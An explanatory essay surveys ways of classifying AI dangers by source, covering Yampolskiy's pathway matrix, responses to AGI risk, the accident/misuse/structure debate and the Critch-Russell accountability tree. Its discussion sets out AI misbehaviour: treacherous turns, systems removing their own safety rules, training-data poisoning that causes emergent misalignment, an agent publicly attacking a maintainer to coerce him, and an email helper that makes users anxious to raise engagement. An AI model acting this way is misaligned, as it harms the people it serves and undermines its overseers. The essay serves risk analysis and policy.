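# Classifying AI Dangers by Their Source: What It Shows and Why It Does Not Prescribe Solutions

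## What it means to classify a danger by its source

Classifying AI dangers by source means sorting them by whether the harm begins with a person or with the software, on purpose or by accident, and during development or after other people have started using the system. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy set out an early classification of this kind in 2015. A team at MIT has since sorted a database of 1,725 risks along similar lines, and the European Union has drawn up a list of risk sources for developers of the most capable models. These schemes help regulators, companies and auditors compare lists of risks, report accidents and look for gaps in their plans. They rely on a few terms from safety engineering.

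### A wrong dose

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A nurse asks it what dose of an antibiotic to give a child whose kidneys are failing. The chatbot replies, in a confident tone, with a dose five times too high. The nurse gives that dose, and the child has a seizure.

The case is invented but plausible. Between July and September 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026, *User Beware*) put three kidney cases to the free versions of six chatbots. On average, the advice matched the dosing literature 63% of the time, ranging from 28% for the worst chatbot to 94% for the best. When one investigator asked the same chatbot the same question three times, the highest daily dose it gave was up to eleven times the lowest. Newer models may do better, but ECRI, an independent patient-safety organisation, ranks the misuse of chatbots first among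 health technology hazards for 2026 (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*).

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In the hospital example, the harm is the seizure. The wrong number on the screen is not yet a harm, because the nurse might have caught it. The guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines it as a condition that can result in harm. Here the hazard is that a chatbot sometimes states the wrong dose on a ward where nurses act on what it tells them. This hazard existed before the seizure and will remain afterward unless somebody changes something.

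Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting that harm. Suppose nurses ask about doses 1,000 times a month, the chatbot makes a serious error once in 200 answers, and a colleague or an alarm catches four errors in five. The hospital should then expect about one harmful overdose a month. The risk also depends on how severe that overdose is, which could mean a day of nausea or a death. The EU's AI Act also defines risk as the combination of probability and severity. ISO's general vocabulary for risk management uses a wider definition which, as *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) points out, includes good effects as well as bad ones.

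The source of a danger lies further back. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, take over ISO's definition of a risk source as an element that "alone or in combination" can give rise to risk, and they place it causally upstream of harm. In plainer words, a danger source is the actor, condition or event from which a harm starts. The hospital has at least five candidates:

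- The training data contained few cases of children with kidney failure, or an outdated dosing table.
- The chatbot's designers tuned it to answer every question and to sound sure of itself, which is how ECRI describe chatbots in general.
- The nurse typed the child's weight in pounds where the chatbot expected kilograms.
- An attacker altered the drug reference file that the chatbot consults.
- The hospital's procedures required no second check at night.

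The seizure looks the same whichever of these caused it, and several may have contributed. An outdated table does no harm on a ward where a pharmacist checks every dose, so the seizure may have required both the outdated table and the missing check.

A separate list contains the harms, which are the seizure, perhaps a lasting brain injury, and perhaps the nurse's distress. No entry on that list refers to data or attackers.

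A third list contains mitigations, the actions that make a harm less likely or less severe. ISO/IEC give first priority to a design that is safe in itself, then to guards and protective devices, and last to information for users. A safer design might have the chatbot copy doses from a table that the hospital's pharmacists have approved. A guard might be an infusion pump that will not run above a set limit. Information might be a warning on the screen, though a tired nurse can ignore it. ECRI recommends that users check chatbots' answers with a knowledgeable source, and that hospitals train their staff, audit the tools and set up committees to govern them.

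The entries in the three lists do not match one to one. The pump limit would have stopped the overdose whether it came from bad data, a mistake by the nurse or an attack. If the source is bad data, the remedy could be better data, the approved table, the pump limit, or all three.

### How developers build, release and update a model

Many source classifications sort dangers by when they arise as well as by who or what caused them, so it helps to know the stages a model passes through. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists six. First, developers collect and clean the data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model while a learning algorithm adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with rewards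 for good answers, testing it between rounds until the results meet their specifications. They then integrate the model into a system by joining it to a chat window, content filters and perhaps a database. Deployment makes the system available for use. Afterwards, developers monitor it and issue updates, often with further training. Different firms may handle different stages. For example, one company might train the hospital's model, another might build the medical chatbot on top of it, and the hospital might put it on the wards.

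Classifications often reduce these stages to two, before and after deployment, divided when people other than the developers begin to use the system. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, use this division for the MIT database but acknowledge that it simplifies, because developers deploy, monitor, retrain and redeploy in continuous cycles. If the hospital's chatbot ran well for a year and then received an update with a faulty dosing table, the fault arose after the chatbot was deployed but before the update was. Developers also use their own systems in-house, which Bengio and colleagues count as a form of deployment. AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps with little supervision, also complicate the division. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), their risky properties do not stay within one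 stage, and tests before deployment are a weak guide to what agents do in use. The Singapore document still keeps the conventional stages so that its advice fits existing standards and regulations.

### Sorting by source and sorting by harm

The same events can be correctly sorted by the harm they cause or by their source. For example, one hospital's chatbot causes a child to be given an overdose because its training data were poor. Another hospital's chatbot causes the same harm because an attacker altered its drug file. A bank's lending software refuses loans to people who would have repaid them, because its training data were poor. Sorting by harm puts the two overdoses together under physical injury, and the refused loans under financial loss or discrimination. If the events are sorted by source, the first overdose belongs with the refused loans under flawed data, and the attack is in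 a separate class.

Slattery and colleagues found both habits when they reviewed existing lists of AI risks. Some frameworks covered how, when or why a risk might emerge. Others covered outcomes but not their causes. The team tried to merge the two approaches into one scheme, but specific harms often did not fit the causal categories, which were also too broad to be useful by themselves. They ended with two taxonomies, one of causes and one of "domains", and classified each risk in both where its description allowed. The domain taxonomy includes both harms and hazards, such as an AI system's lack of robustness.

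The same distinction appears in the study of incidents, meaning events in which an AI system is implicated in harm or, by some definitions, in a near miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) separates taxonomies of why an incident occurred from taxonomies of what harm it caused. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, hosts both kinds without making any taxonomy official, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

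### Tests of a taxonomy

*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) provides a much-used list of tests for judging a set of categories. The categories should be mutually exclusive, so that an item in one category belongs in no other; exhaustive, so that every item has a place; unambiguous; repeatable, so that anyone who applies the scheme again gets the same result; acceptable to people in the field; and useful for gaining insight into the field. Newer methods keep the first two tests. For example, *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) follows a widely used procedure under which the options within each dimension should be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive.

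The hospital's five candidate sources would be hard to fit to the first test. If the designers chose the outdated table, the case belongs under both data and design. Howard and Longstaff found the same problem in lists of computer attacks, which had separate entries for "virus" and "logic bomb" although a virus may contain a logic bomb. Any scheme can formally pass the second test by adding a category called "other", but they regarded such categories as a sign that a list might be incomplete.

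Repeatability is something researchers can measure. They give the same items to several people who work independently and count how often the labels match. A raw percentage flatters the scheme, since people who label at random will agree some of the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two clerks sort 100 incidents into "caused by a human" and "caused by AI", and agree on 80. If each clerk uses both labels equally often, chance alone would produce agreement on 50, and kappa is 0.6. If each clerk labels 90 of the 100 "caused by AI", chance alone would produce agreement on 82, and the same 80 matches give a kappa slightly below zero.

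The tests also conflict with one another. A taxonomy with the single category "harm involving AI" is exclusive, exhaustive and repeatable, but useless. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories for AI incidents can be exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. Howard and Longstaff expected even a satisfactory taxonomy to fall short on some of their six tests, because any taxonomy only approximates reality.

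### One word for several things, several words for one

Psychologists use the term "jingle-jangle fallacies" for giving different things the same name, or the same thing different names. Slattery and colleagues see both in writing about AI risk. For example, "privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data, or to freedom from government surveillance.

"Misuse" is more troublesome because its meaning varies. ECRI use it for clinicians and patients who rely unwisely on a chatbot but mean no harm. ISO/IEC use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. In AI safety, "misuse" usually means deliberate harm, which Bengio and colleagues call "malicious use". In that sense, the attacker who altered the drug file misused the chatbot, but the nurse who trusted it did not. "Systemic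 risk" also has two meanings. Under EU law it is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, whereas for Bengio and colleagues it arises from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society.

Writers just as often use different terms for the same thing. What Gipiškis and colleagues call a risk source, some standards call a hazard, and the team say they have no strong opinion about which word is better. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), what safety engineers call a "hazardous event" appears to match what alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the ends that people intend, call a "threat model". Translation adds to the confusion. Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online vocabulary, has a note that the French *risque* can mean either risk or hazard.

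Inconsistent terms make incidents hard to count. Howard and Longstaff began their work because security teams each used their own terms and so could not combine or compare the information they held. If one hospital files its chatbot overdose under "misuse", another under "malfunction" and a third under "medication error", a search for any one of these terms will miss the other two cases. Definitions can also affect whether an event counts as an incident at all. If the nurse had spotted the wrong dose in time, the event could still enter the AI Incident Database, which accepts near misses, but it would not be a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, because no one would have been harmed. Sidhu and colleagues treat clashing definitions as a worse problem than competing taxonomies, because a legal definition fixes who must report what, while several taxonomies can be used side by side to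 answer different questions.

### Describing and prescribing

The statement that the training data contained few children with kidney failure describes a source of danger without prescribing a remedy, such as requiring a pharmacist to confirm every dose for these children. Gipiškis and colleagues deliberately keep description and prescription apart. Their catalogue covers both risk sources and measures against them, but it only explains what each one is. It leaves out whether or when anyone should use a measure, although the team calls this information crucial for any regulation that people can act on.

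ISO/IEC set out what has to happen between finding a hazard and choosing a remedy. The people in charge identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and establish the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. They identify the hazards at each stage of the product's life, estimate the risk from each, and reduce that risk only if they judge it intolerable. Whether a risk is tolerable depends on society's current values, cost and what is technically achievable, and none of these is a fact about where the danger came from. The remedy must also not create another intolerable risk. For example, if a hospital forbids its chatbot to discuss doses, nurses may ask a free chatbot on their phones instead.

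Some engineering methods guide an analyst through this work to a list of safeguards, whereas a source classification produces a list of categories. The hospital's case might be listed as "unintentional, after deployment, flawed data", and the hospital would still have to decide whether to retrain the chatbot, restrict it, put a limit on the pump or hire a pharmacist for the night shift.

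## Yampolskiy's eight pathways to dangerous AI

The five candidate sources in the hospital example were guesses, and nothing showed whether a sixth was missing. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) tried to cover all the possible sources with a grid. He wanted to know how AI systems become hazardous, and as far as he knew, nobody had classified the pathways systematically before. The six-page paper came out in February 2016 in the proceedings of a workshop in Phoenix, as *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence*.

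The rows of the grid show the stage at which a system becomes dangerous, and the columns show the cause. Three of the causes lie outside the system: deliberate actions, the side effects of poor design, and a mixed category that Yampolskiy calls the environment. The fourth, "independently", covers changes that a system makes to itself.

| Stage | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
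|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | a | c | e | g |
| After deployment | b | d | f | h |

### The cells and their examples

Cell a holds systems that somebody deliberately makes dangerous during development. Military robots and cyber weapons belong here, since people build them to do damage, and so does software that a criminal writes to run an illegal market while avoiding the blame. A well-meant project can also end up in this cell if a programmer, a tester or even a janitor with the right access sabotages the code, if hackers break in and change it, or if someone slips unsafe examples into the training data.

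In cell b, the developers release a safe system and someone corrupts it afterwards. In Yampolskiy's neatest example, a hacker changes the fitness function, the formula that scores how well a system is doing. A medical system might try to maximize a score equal to minus the number of cancer cases. If a hacker deletes the minus sign, the system will use the same skill to cause as much cancer as it can. Other attacks need less expertise. A user can lie to the system or order it to hurt someone, and a blackmailer can threaten something it values. Yampolskiy also includes activists who free an unsafe system from a laboratory that never meant to release it, which is an odd fit because the system was already unsafe.

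Mistakes in design (cell c) were already the most discussed source of danger in 2015. They include bugs, badly weighted goals, and goals that ignore human safety. Yampolskiy also lists more unusual mistakes, such as copying the brain of an unvetted person into a computer, which would copy traits like greed and envy too. Another is failing to build a system that accepts correction, which would stop its makers from fixing any other mistake they discovered later.

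After deployment (cell d), a system may mishear its orders, because "recognize speech" sounds much like "wreck a nice beach". A user may give a command without thinking it through. An AI lawyer may find dangerous loopholes in the law, and a system that only answers questions may seek extra computing power whatever the consequences. Yampolskiy also puts undetected bugs and misaligned goals here, although these must have entered before release. The border between c and d therefore sometimes depends on when a fault becomes apparent rather than when it began.

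The environment column is the most speculative. Cell e contains complete systems that nobody designed, such as one decoded from an extraterrestrial signal or copied from an animal's brain. Cell f is based on a known hardware fault, in which manufacturing defects or cosmic rays occasionally flip a single bit of computer memory. If one bit recorded that a system was friendly, a flip could make it hostile. Yampolskiy thinks this is highly unlikely but says people should address it because the probability is not zero, a standard that would require them to address every failure anyone can imagine.

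Cells g and h concern systems that rewrite themselves to become more capable, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. While it is still improving (g), such a system may start to pursue its own goals and compete with living things for resources. Once it surpasses people (h), it may stimulate its own reward signal instead of doing its job, or remove its safety rules because it treats them as errors of reasoning. It may also behave well for years until it is strong enough to take over, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Yampolskiy gives only one real incident for cell h, a much milder one in which IBM's question-answering system Watson picked up swearing from bad data. Because people chose that data, the case would fit at least as well under mistakes.

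### Overlaps and gaps

Yampolskiy concedes that problems may enter at both stages and that most would fit several cells, so he put each where it was most likely to occur. For self-improving systems, he finds the line between the stages "very blurry" and suggests dividing the stages instead at the point where the system reaches human-level ability or higher. He therefore gives up mutual exclusivity, one of Howard and Longstaff's tests.

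The matrix is also hard to apply consistently. Two research teams, one of which included Yampolskiy himself, put much the same case in different cells. Slattery and colleagues, who took the matrix as the starting point for the MIT scheme, place a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain in cell b. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, put AI-made disinformation in cell a. Both choices are defensible, because the propagandist is misusing a finished tool and also producing something harmful by design. Aliman and colleagues also report that they found some cases hard to place, either between c and d or, depending on one's ethical views, between c and a.

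Moral disagreement causes a further difficulty. Yampolskiy imagines one AI that correctly enforces Sharia law for the Islamic State and another that correctly enforces liberal democracy for the West. Each looks malevolent to the other side. He lists both under mistakes, although each works exactly as its makers intended and so involves no mistake in the ordinary sense.

Yampolskiy's pathways do not clearly cover every cause in the hospital case. The attacker who altered the drug file belongs in cell b, the outdated data and the overconfident tuning in c, and the nurse who typed pounds instead of kilograms in d. The missing second check at night has no obvious cell, because Yampolskiy asks how the AI became dangerous, and the missing check did not change the chatbot. Yet the missing check might have been the easiest problem to fix.

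### Is malice by design the worst danger?

Yampolskiy's main argument is that AI systems deliberately designed to do harm are the most important problem in AI safety. He reasons that a malicious designer can include every other kind of unsafe component, so these systems must be the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against.

Imagine a list of all the harmful systems that could arise by mistake, from the environment or through self-modification. If a malicious designer could build every system on that list, and others besides, then the worst deliberate system is at least as harmful as the worst accidental one:

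greatest possible harm (deliberate) ≥ greatest possible harm (accidental)

The step is valid, but its premise assumes a designer with unlimited means. People can copy a flaw on purpose only if they know how to produce it, and some accidents come from flaws that nobody understands. A criminal gang may also lack the money and computers to build the most powerful systems, which well-meaning companies can afford.

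The sign in the formula also matters because it allows for a tie. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argue in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that a powerful system merely indifferent to human survival could cause human extinction. If a mistake can cause extinction, malice can be worse only if it causes something worse than extinction.

Above all, the argument considers the worst case and leaves out likelihood. Suppose that malicious systems cause one disaster every thousand years and kill 100,000 people each time, while mistakes cause one every ten years and kill 5,000. The malicious disaster is twenty times as large, but malice kills an average of 100 people a year and mistakes kill 500. These numbers are invented and different ones could reverse the result, so a policymaker would need real ones. Otjacques (2019), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*,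 observes that the matrix is meant to cover all pathways regardless of their likelihood or severity. Someone who cares most about outcomes from which humanity could not recover may still put the worst case first, but that is a value judgement that does not follow from the matrix.

Some expert opinion on likelihood partly supports Yampolskiy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it relatively implausible that a mistake alone could lead to severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering generally keeps such risks low. Its example of a mistake is an AI system that missed a joke and suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. But the paper counts an output as a mistake only if the system did not know that it would cause harm the developer did not intend. Yampolskiy's column is much wider and includes systems with misaligned goals, which might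 know that they would cause such harm, so DeepMind's assessment does not cover them.

The claim that malice is hardest to defend against needs separate support. *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (Aliman, Elands and colleagues, 2020) argues that a malicious designer has full access to the system and that nobody can predict what a creative attacker will try next. It also compares two versions of the same worldwide system, one with goals its makers got wrong and one with goals an enemy chose, and finds the second more worrying. That seems right if the two are equally capable. However, Yampolskiy co-wrote this paper too, so it is not an independent endorsement. One point against the claim is that the threat of prison may deter a person but has no effect on a bug.

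Yampolskiy uses the argument better in his reply to sceptics, who said that the supposed dangers of AI were side effects of particular designs and might never appear. That objection does not apply to a system that somebody builds to be dangerous. This is a good reason to study malicious AI, but not to rank it first.

### Whether little could be done

Yampolskiy is pessimistic about preventing the deliberate dangers. Once AI is widespread, he writes, little could be done about cells a and b, and very little could prevent people from creating malevolent AI until doing so is a crime. Criminalization is therefore one remedy, and the paper mentions others. A campaign by human rights and arms control groups seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Some writers hope that an early, benevolent superintelligence would stop anyone from building a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks this plan might work but will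 very probably fail.

More ordinary precautions would also help with some of his examples. A company worried about the saboteur can limit who may change the code and have a second person review every change. It can record where its training data came from, and keep a protected copy of the fitness function to compare with the one in use, which would reveal the missing minus sign. None of this would hinder an army that builds its own weapon, because the people who control the code want the harm. The army and the janitor are both in cell a, but Yampolskiy's pessimism is reasonable about the army and mistaken about the janitor. To choose a response, a government has to know whether the developer is the victim or the culprit, which the cell does not show.

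### The survey of solutions

Yampolskiy begins the paper by saying that properly handling a dangerous AI requires understanding how it got that way. He ends by describing the paper as "essentially a classified list of ways an AI system could become a problem". He refers readers to an earlier survey he wrote with the researcher Kaj Sotala for possible solutions.

Sotala and Yampolskiy are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide variety of tasks, and with catastrophes that would kill at least ten million. They sort the proposed responses by where each one acts:

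- **Societal proposals** are for governments, researchers and the public. They include review boards like those that oversee medical experiments, funding for safety research, enhancing human minds so that people can keep up, banning AGI, and doing nothing.
- **External constraints** limit a system from outside. Operators might confine it to an isolated computer, mix questions with known answers among the real ones to test its honesty, or set other AGIs to watch it.
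- **Internal constraints** are part of the design. In value learning, for instance, designers give the system a range of possible goals and have it work out which one best matches what people want. In formal verification, the system must prove mathematically that a change to its own code will leave its goals intact.

The two authors themselves favour regulation, confinement and a few other measures that might provide more time in the medium term. In the long run, they consider value learning the most reliable approach, if anyone can make it work. They dismiss giving up the technology altogether because they know of no precedent for permanently abandoning anything so widely useful.

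These groups do not correspond to the eight cells. The word "external" might suggest that they do, but Yampolskiy uses it in the matrix for causes outside the system, while in the survey it describes restrictions that people impose from outside. A design mistake is an external cause, and value learning, an internal constraint, is one response to it. A system that rewrites itself is an internal cause, and operators might respond by confining it. Neither paper matches responses to cells, but a rough attempt for four of the proposals looks like this:

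| Response | Cells where it could help | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | a, c, g | A secret project never applies for review |
| Confinement | c, e, g, h | Activists or hackers let the system out (b) |
| Value learning | c, d | A malicious designer leaves it out (a) |
| Formal verification | c, g, h | A cosmic ray changes the hardware that the proof took for granted (f) |

Each response covers several cells, and cell c appears in every row. The survey also gives the least coverage to malicious design, which Yampolskiy's later paper treats as the gravest problem. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that they focus on AGIs that behave in unexpected and harmful ways even when their owners mean well, which leaves out most of cells a and b. Some of the societal proposals would still apply to those cells, but most of the technical proposals assume a cooperative designer.

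The survey also discusses factors that the matrix does not record. One is how fast AI becomes more powerful. Society can adapt its laws and correct its errors if the change takes decades, but not if it takes weeks. Another is how capable the system is compared with its guards. Confinement may hold a modest AGI but, according to the survey, would be useless against a truly superintelligent one. A third is competition, because restrictions make a system less useful and so give its owners a reason to remove them. Two systems in cell h could therefore need quite different measures.

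### Cells with real cases

In 2020, Aliman and colleagues looked for real events only in cells a to d of the matrix, where they considered the risks already real. For cell a they list a fraudster who cloned a chief executive's voice and obtained about $243,000 from a British company, and pornographic fakes that put women's faces on other people's bodies. Cell c includes facial recognition that misidentifies people from groups with few examples in the training data. Cell d includes facial recognition that failed when people wore masks during the pandemic.

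In cell b they found almost only security research, though they suspected that criminals might be exploiting weaknesses the public did not know about. Otjacques describes one such experiment, in which researchers put stickers on road signs and an image classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign in every test condition. The stickers did not change the classifier, and its weakness dated from training, so the case belongs partly in c.

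Newer work has strengthened the evidence for one part of cell a, deliberate corruption of the training data. Earlier research had found that training a model further on intentionally insecure computer code may lead it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced this effect under a wide range of conditions, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models that reason step by step before they answer. These experiments show that the pathway exists, but not how often anyone uses it.

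The closest thing to a real case in cell h is an incident that Anthropic (2026) recounts. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a change of mind. According to Anthropic, nobody had to corrupt the agent for this to happen. But Yampolskiy defines internal causes as self-modifications, and publishing an article is not a self-modification, so on a strict reading the case might belong in cell d. Otjacques knew of no real case for cell e. For cell f, Yampolskiy cites faulty bits but no AI that became dangerous because of one.

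### Later versions of the matrix

In their paper on error correction, Aliman and colleagues changed the matrix because they thought its column for internal causes mixed systems that can reason about what they could do, or could have done, with systems that cannot. They separated the two and put all the AI of their day in the second group. They thought only systems in the first group could cause harm by their own intention, so they split that group's internal causes into "on purpose" and "by mistake". Current language models readily write out such what-if reasoning, but whether this meets the definition is disputed.

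The change affects who is to blame. Under the team's definition, a system of the simpler kind cannot betray anyone. If it appears to make a treacherous turn, its designers made a mistake, and the case moves from cell h to cell c. The matplotlib agent would move too, unless one credits it with intentions. The team insisted on this because psychologists have found that the more harm people see, the more readily they attribute intentions to a machine, which may let its designers escape responsibility.

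In the observatory paper, Aliman and colleagues tried to make up for the lack of any measure of severity. They imagined how each of their real cases might plausibly have turned out worse, and kept those with a version in which somebody died. They kept several kinds of deliberate misuse, including disinformation and sexual blackmail, and excluded all five groups of design failures. This is weak support for Yampolskiy's view of malice, because the result depended on what three people could think of in the time they allowed themselves. One of the excluded groups, for example, included errors in AI-aided diagnosis, although a missed tumour could easily kill.

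The other early criticism was that the matrix is too coarse. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as similar to their own table but with "lower resolution". They replace the two stages with levels of AI power, from today's narrow systems to one that spreads through the galaxy, and divide the causes more finely by who is acting. They also claim more for classification than Yampolskiy does, arguing that the level of power indicates how long people have to prepare, and that knowing who is acting shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself.

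Turchin and Denkenberger accept that accidents usually combine errors at several levels, from missing regulation to careless operators, but believe that most have one main contributor and that most of the effort should go there. Their own example, a crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, counts against this. They list the crash under human error because the safety driver was not watching the road, but a page later they say that the clear remedy is to make the software better at recognising pedestrians.

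## Sorting by responsibility: accident, misuse, structure and the Critch–Russell decision tree

Turchin and Denkenberger attribute the fatal Uber crash to human error. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace it further back, to pressure on the company's engineers. They recount that the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car compare badly with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. A more attentive driver might have prevented the death, but other engineers in the same jobs would have faced the same pressure to take risks.

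### Accident, misuse and structure

Most AI policy discussions at the time divided the risks into deliberate misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division was too narrow because it directs attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. Policymakers then think of ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the guilty, and overlook chances to intervene earlier.

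Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed looking at structure as well. A structural cause is a feature of people's circumstances, usually an incentive, that makes even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do something harmful. If the risk would have stayed about the same had one person behaved differently, the cause is largely structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

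In the Uber case, existing incentives affected how people built an AI system, but AI can also change incentives. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state find another's submarines and missiles, the threatened state might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI, and nobody would have misused a system or let one malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

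They conclude that structural problems generally call for collective action. Within a country, legislatures and courts can change everyone's incentives at once through regulation and liability, but no authority can do the same between countries. The need for collective action rules out relying on one careful company, but it does not determine what the regulation should require.

Structure is also an awkward third category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective on any risk. The Uber crash involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives, so it is an accident with a structural cause. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a later comment, the post's author doubted whether anyone could say when a failure was "mostly" due to malice, incompetence or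 incentives. Bengio and colleagues use the similar categories of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and say that these are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

### Krueger's objection

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues that people should stop using the accident/misuse split without caveats when discussing existential risk ("x-risk"), which includes human extinction. Krueger argues that "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, and so excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, but Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger therefore considers most existential risk from AI structural, like climate change.

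The researcher Steven Byrnes gave the best reply in the comments. He pointed out that people often blame one another for accidents, and that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Newcomers often assume that warnings about AI refer to the second case, and using the word "accident" corrects that assumption. The researcher Rohin Shah added that "structural" may excuse people more than "accident" does, since it sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

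Byrnes seems right about the word, and Krueger about the pair. Whether the developers wanted the outcome is a clear and useful question in most cases, but "accident" and "misuse" do not cover all the answers. Byrnes agreed, and gave the example of two countries that each order an AI to win a war, after which the two systems between them kill everyone. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* sets out a finer scale from law:

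- **Intent:** the person wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the person knew that the harm would be a side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knew that it might be.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known that it might be.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

The Uber engineers would probably count as reckless, a grade that the simple pair leaves out.

Another commenter, zeshen, used guns to defend the split as a guide to remedies. Better safety protocols might prevent accidental shootings, better laws and security might prevent school shootings, and better international relations might prevent wars. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns. Even for guns, remedies don't match the categories exactly, because a locked cabinet protects against both a curious toddler and an angry teenager.

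Krueger also worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, makes much the same point about responsibility. Respondents held general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies primarily responsible for addressing most risks. But where companies compete and the public bears the harm, the companies have reasons not to act on that responsibility, a problem economists call moral hazard. The paper suggests regulation, liability, mandatory insurance or transparency requirements as ways to change this, but a government that agrees about the cause still has to choose among them.

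### The decision tree

Two computer scientists at Berkeley tried to replace such loose categories with a fixed series of yes/no questions. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, consider harms to whole societies and sort them by accountability. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Each question concerns the people who created the AI:

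| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | Go on |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | Go on |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | Go on |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference | Go on |
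| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization | State weaponization |

Critch and Russell give the 2010 "flash crash" as a real example of diffusion of responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. In their much worse hypothetical example, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, then trade mostly with other automated companies because these respond faster. Eventually the companies supply one another with everything they need and use up the farmland and drinking water, and people cannot agree on when or how to stop them.

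Nothing like this has happened with AI agents. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools made for them, the structural risks of agents are still "mostly theoretical".

Another story illustrates the questions. A technology company with over a billion users adds a helper that drafts users' email replies and privately explains each draft to them. When a user accepts a party invitation but will arrive late because of other plans, the helper advises against mentioning those plans, since the host might be jealous or offended. The helper learns from how often users send its drafts, and users send more drafts when it has made them nervous. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes anxious, secretive and easy to offend.

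One company made the helper, so it counts as the work of a unified group. The company presumably expected a feature for a billion people to have a major impact, so the answer to the next question is also yes. It did not expect a substantial risk, so the case falls under "worse than expected", where Critch and Russell put it.

Small changes to the story put it in a different category. If the company thought of the helper as a minor convenience, the harm counts as "bigger than expected". If employees reported the problem and managers carried on because the feature was profitable, it counts as "willful indifference". If ten companies released similar helpers and no single one did much damage, it counts as "diffusion of responsibility".

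The software is the same in all four versions, and so is one possible repair. In the story, the creators wish they had asked users how they felt about their email, as well as measuring how much they used the helper. The versions differ in who has to act. A company that was mistaken might add the question once told of the problem, an indifferent one might need a legal order, and ten competitors might need a common standard. The tree therefore helps show whom a policymaker must influence, but the idea for the repair comes from knowing how the helper learned.

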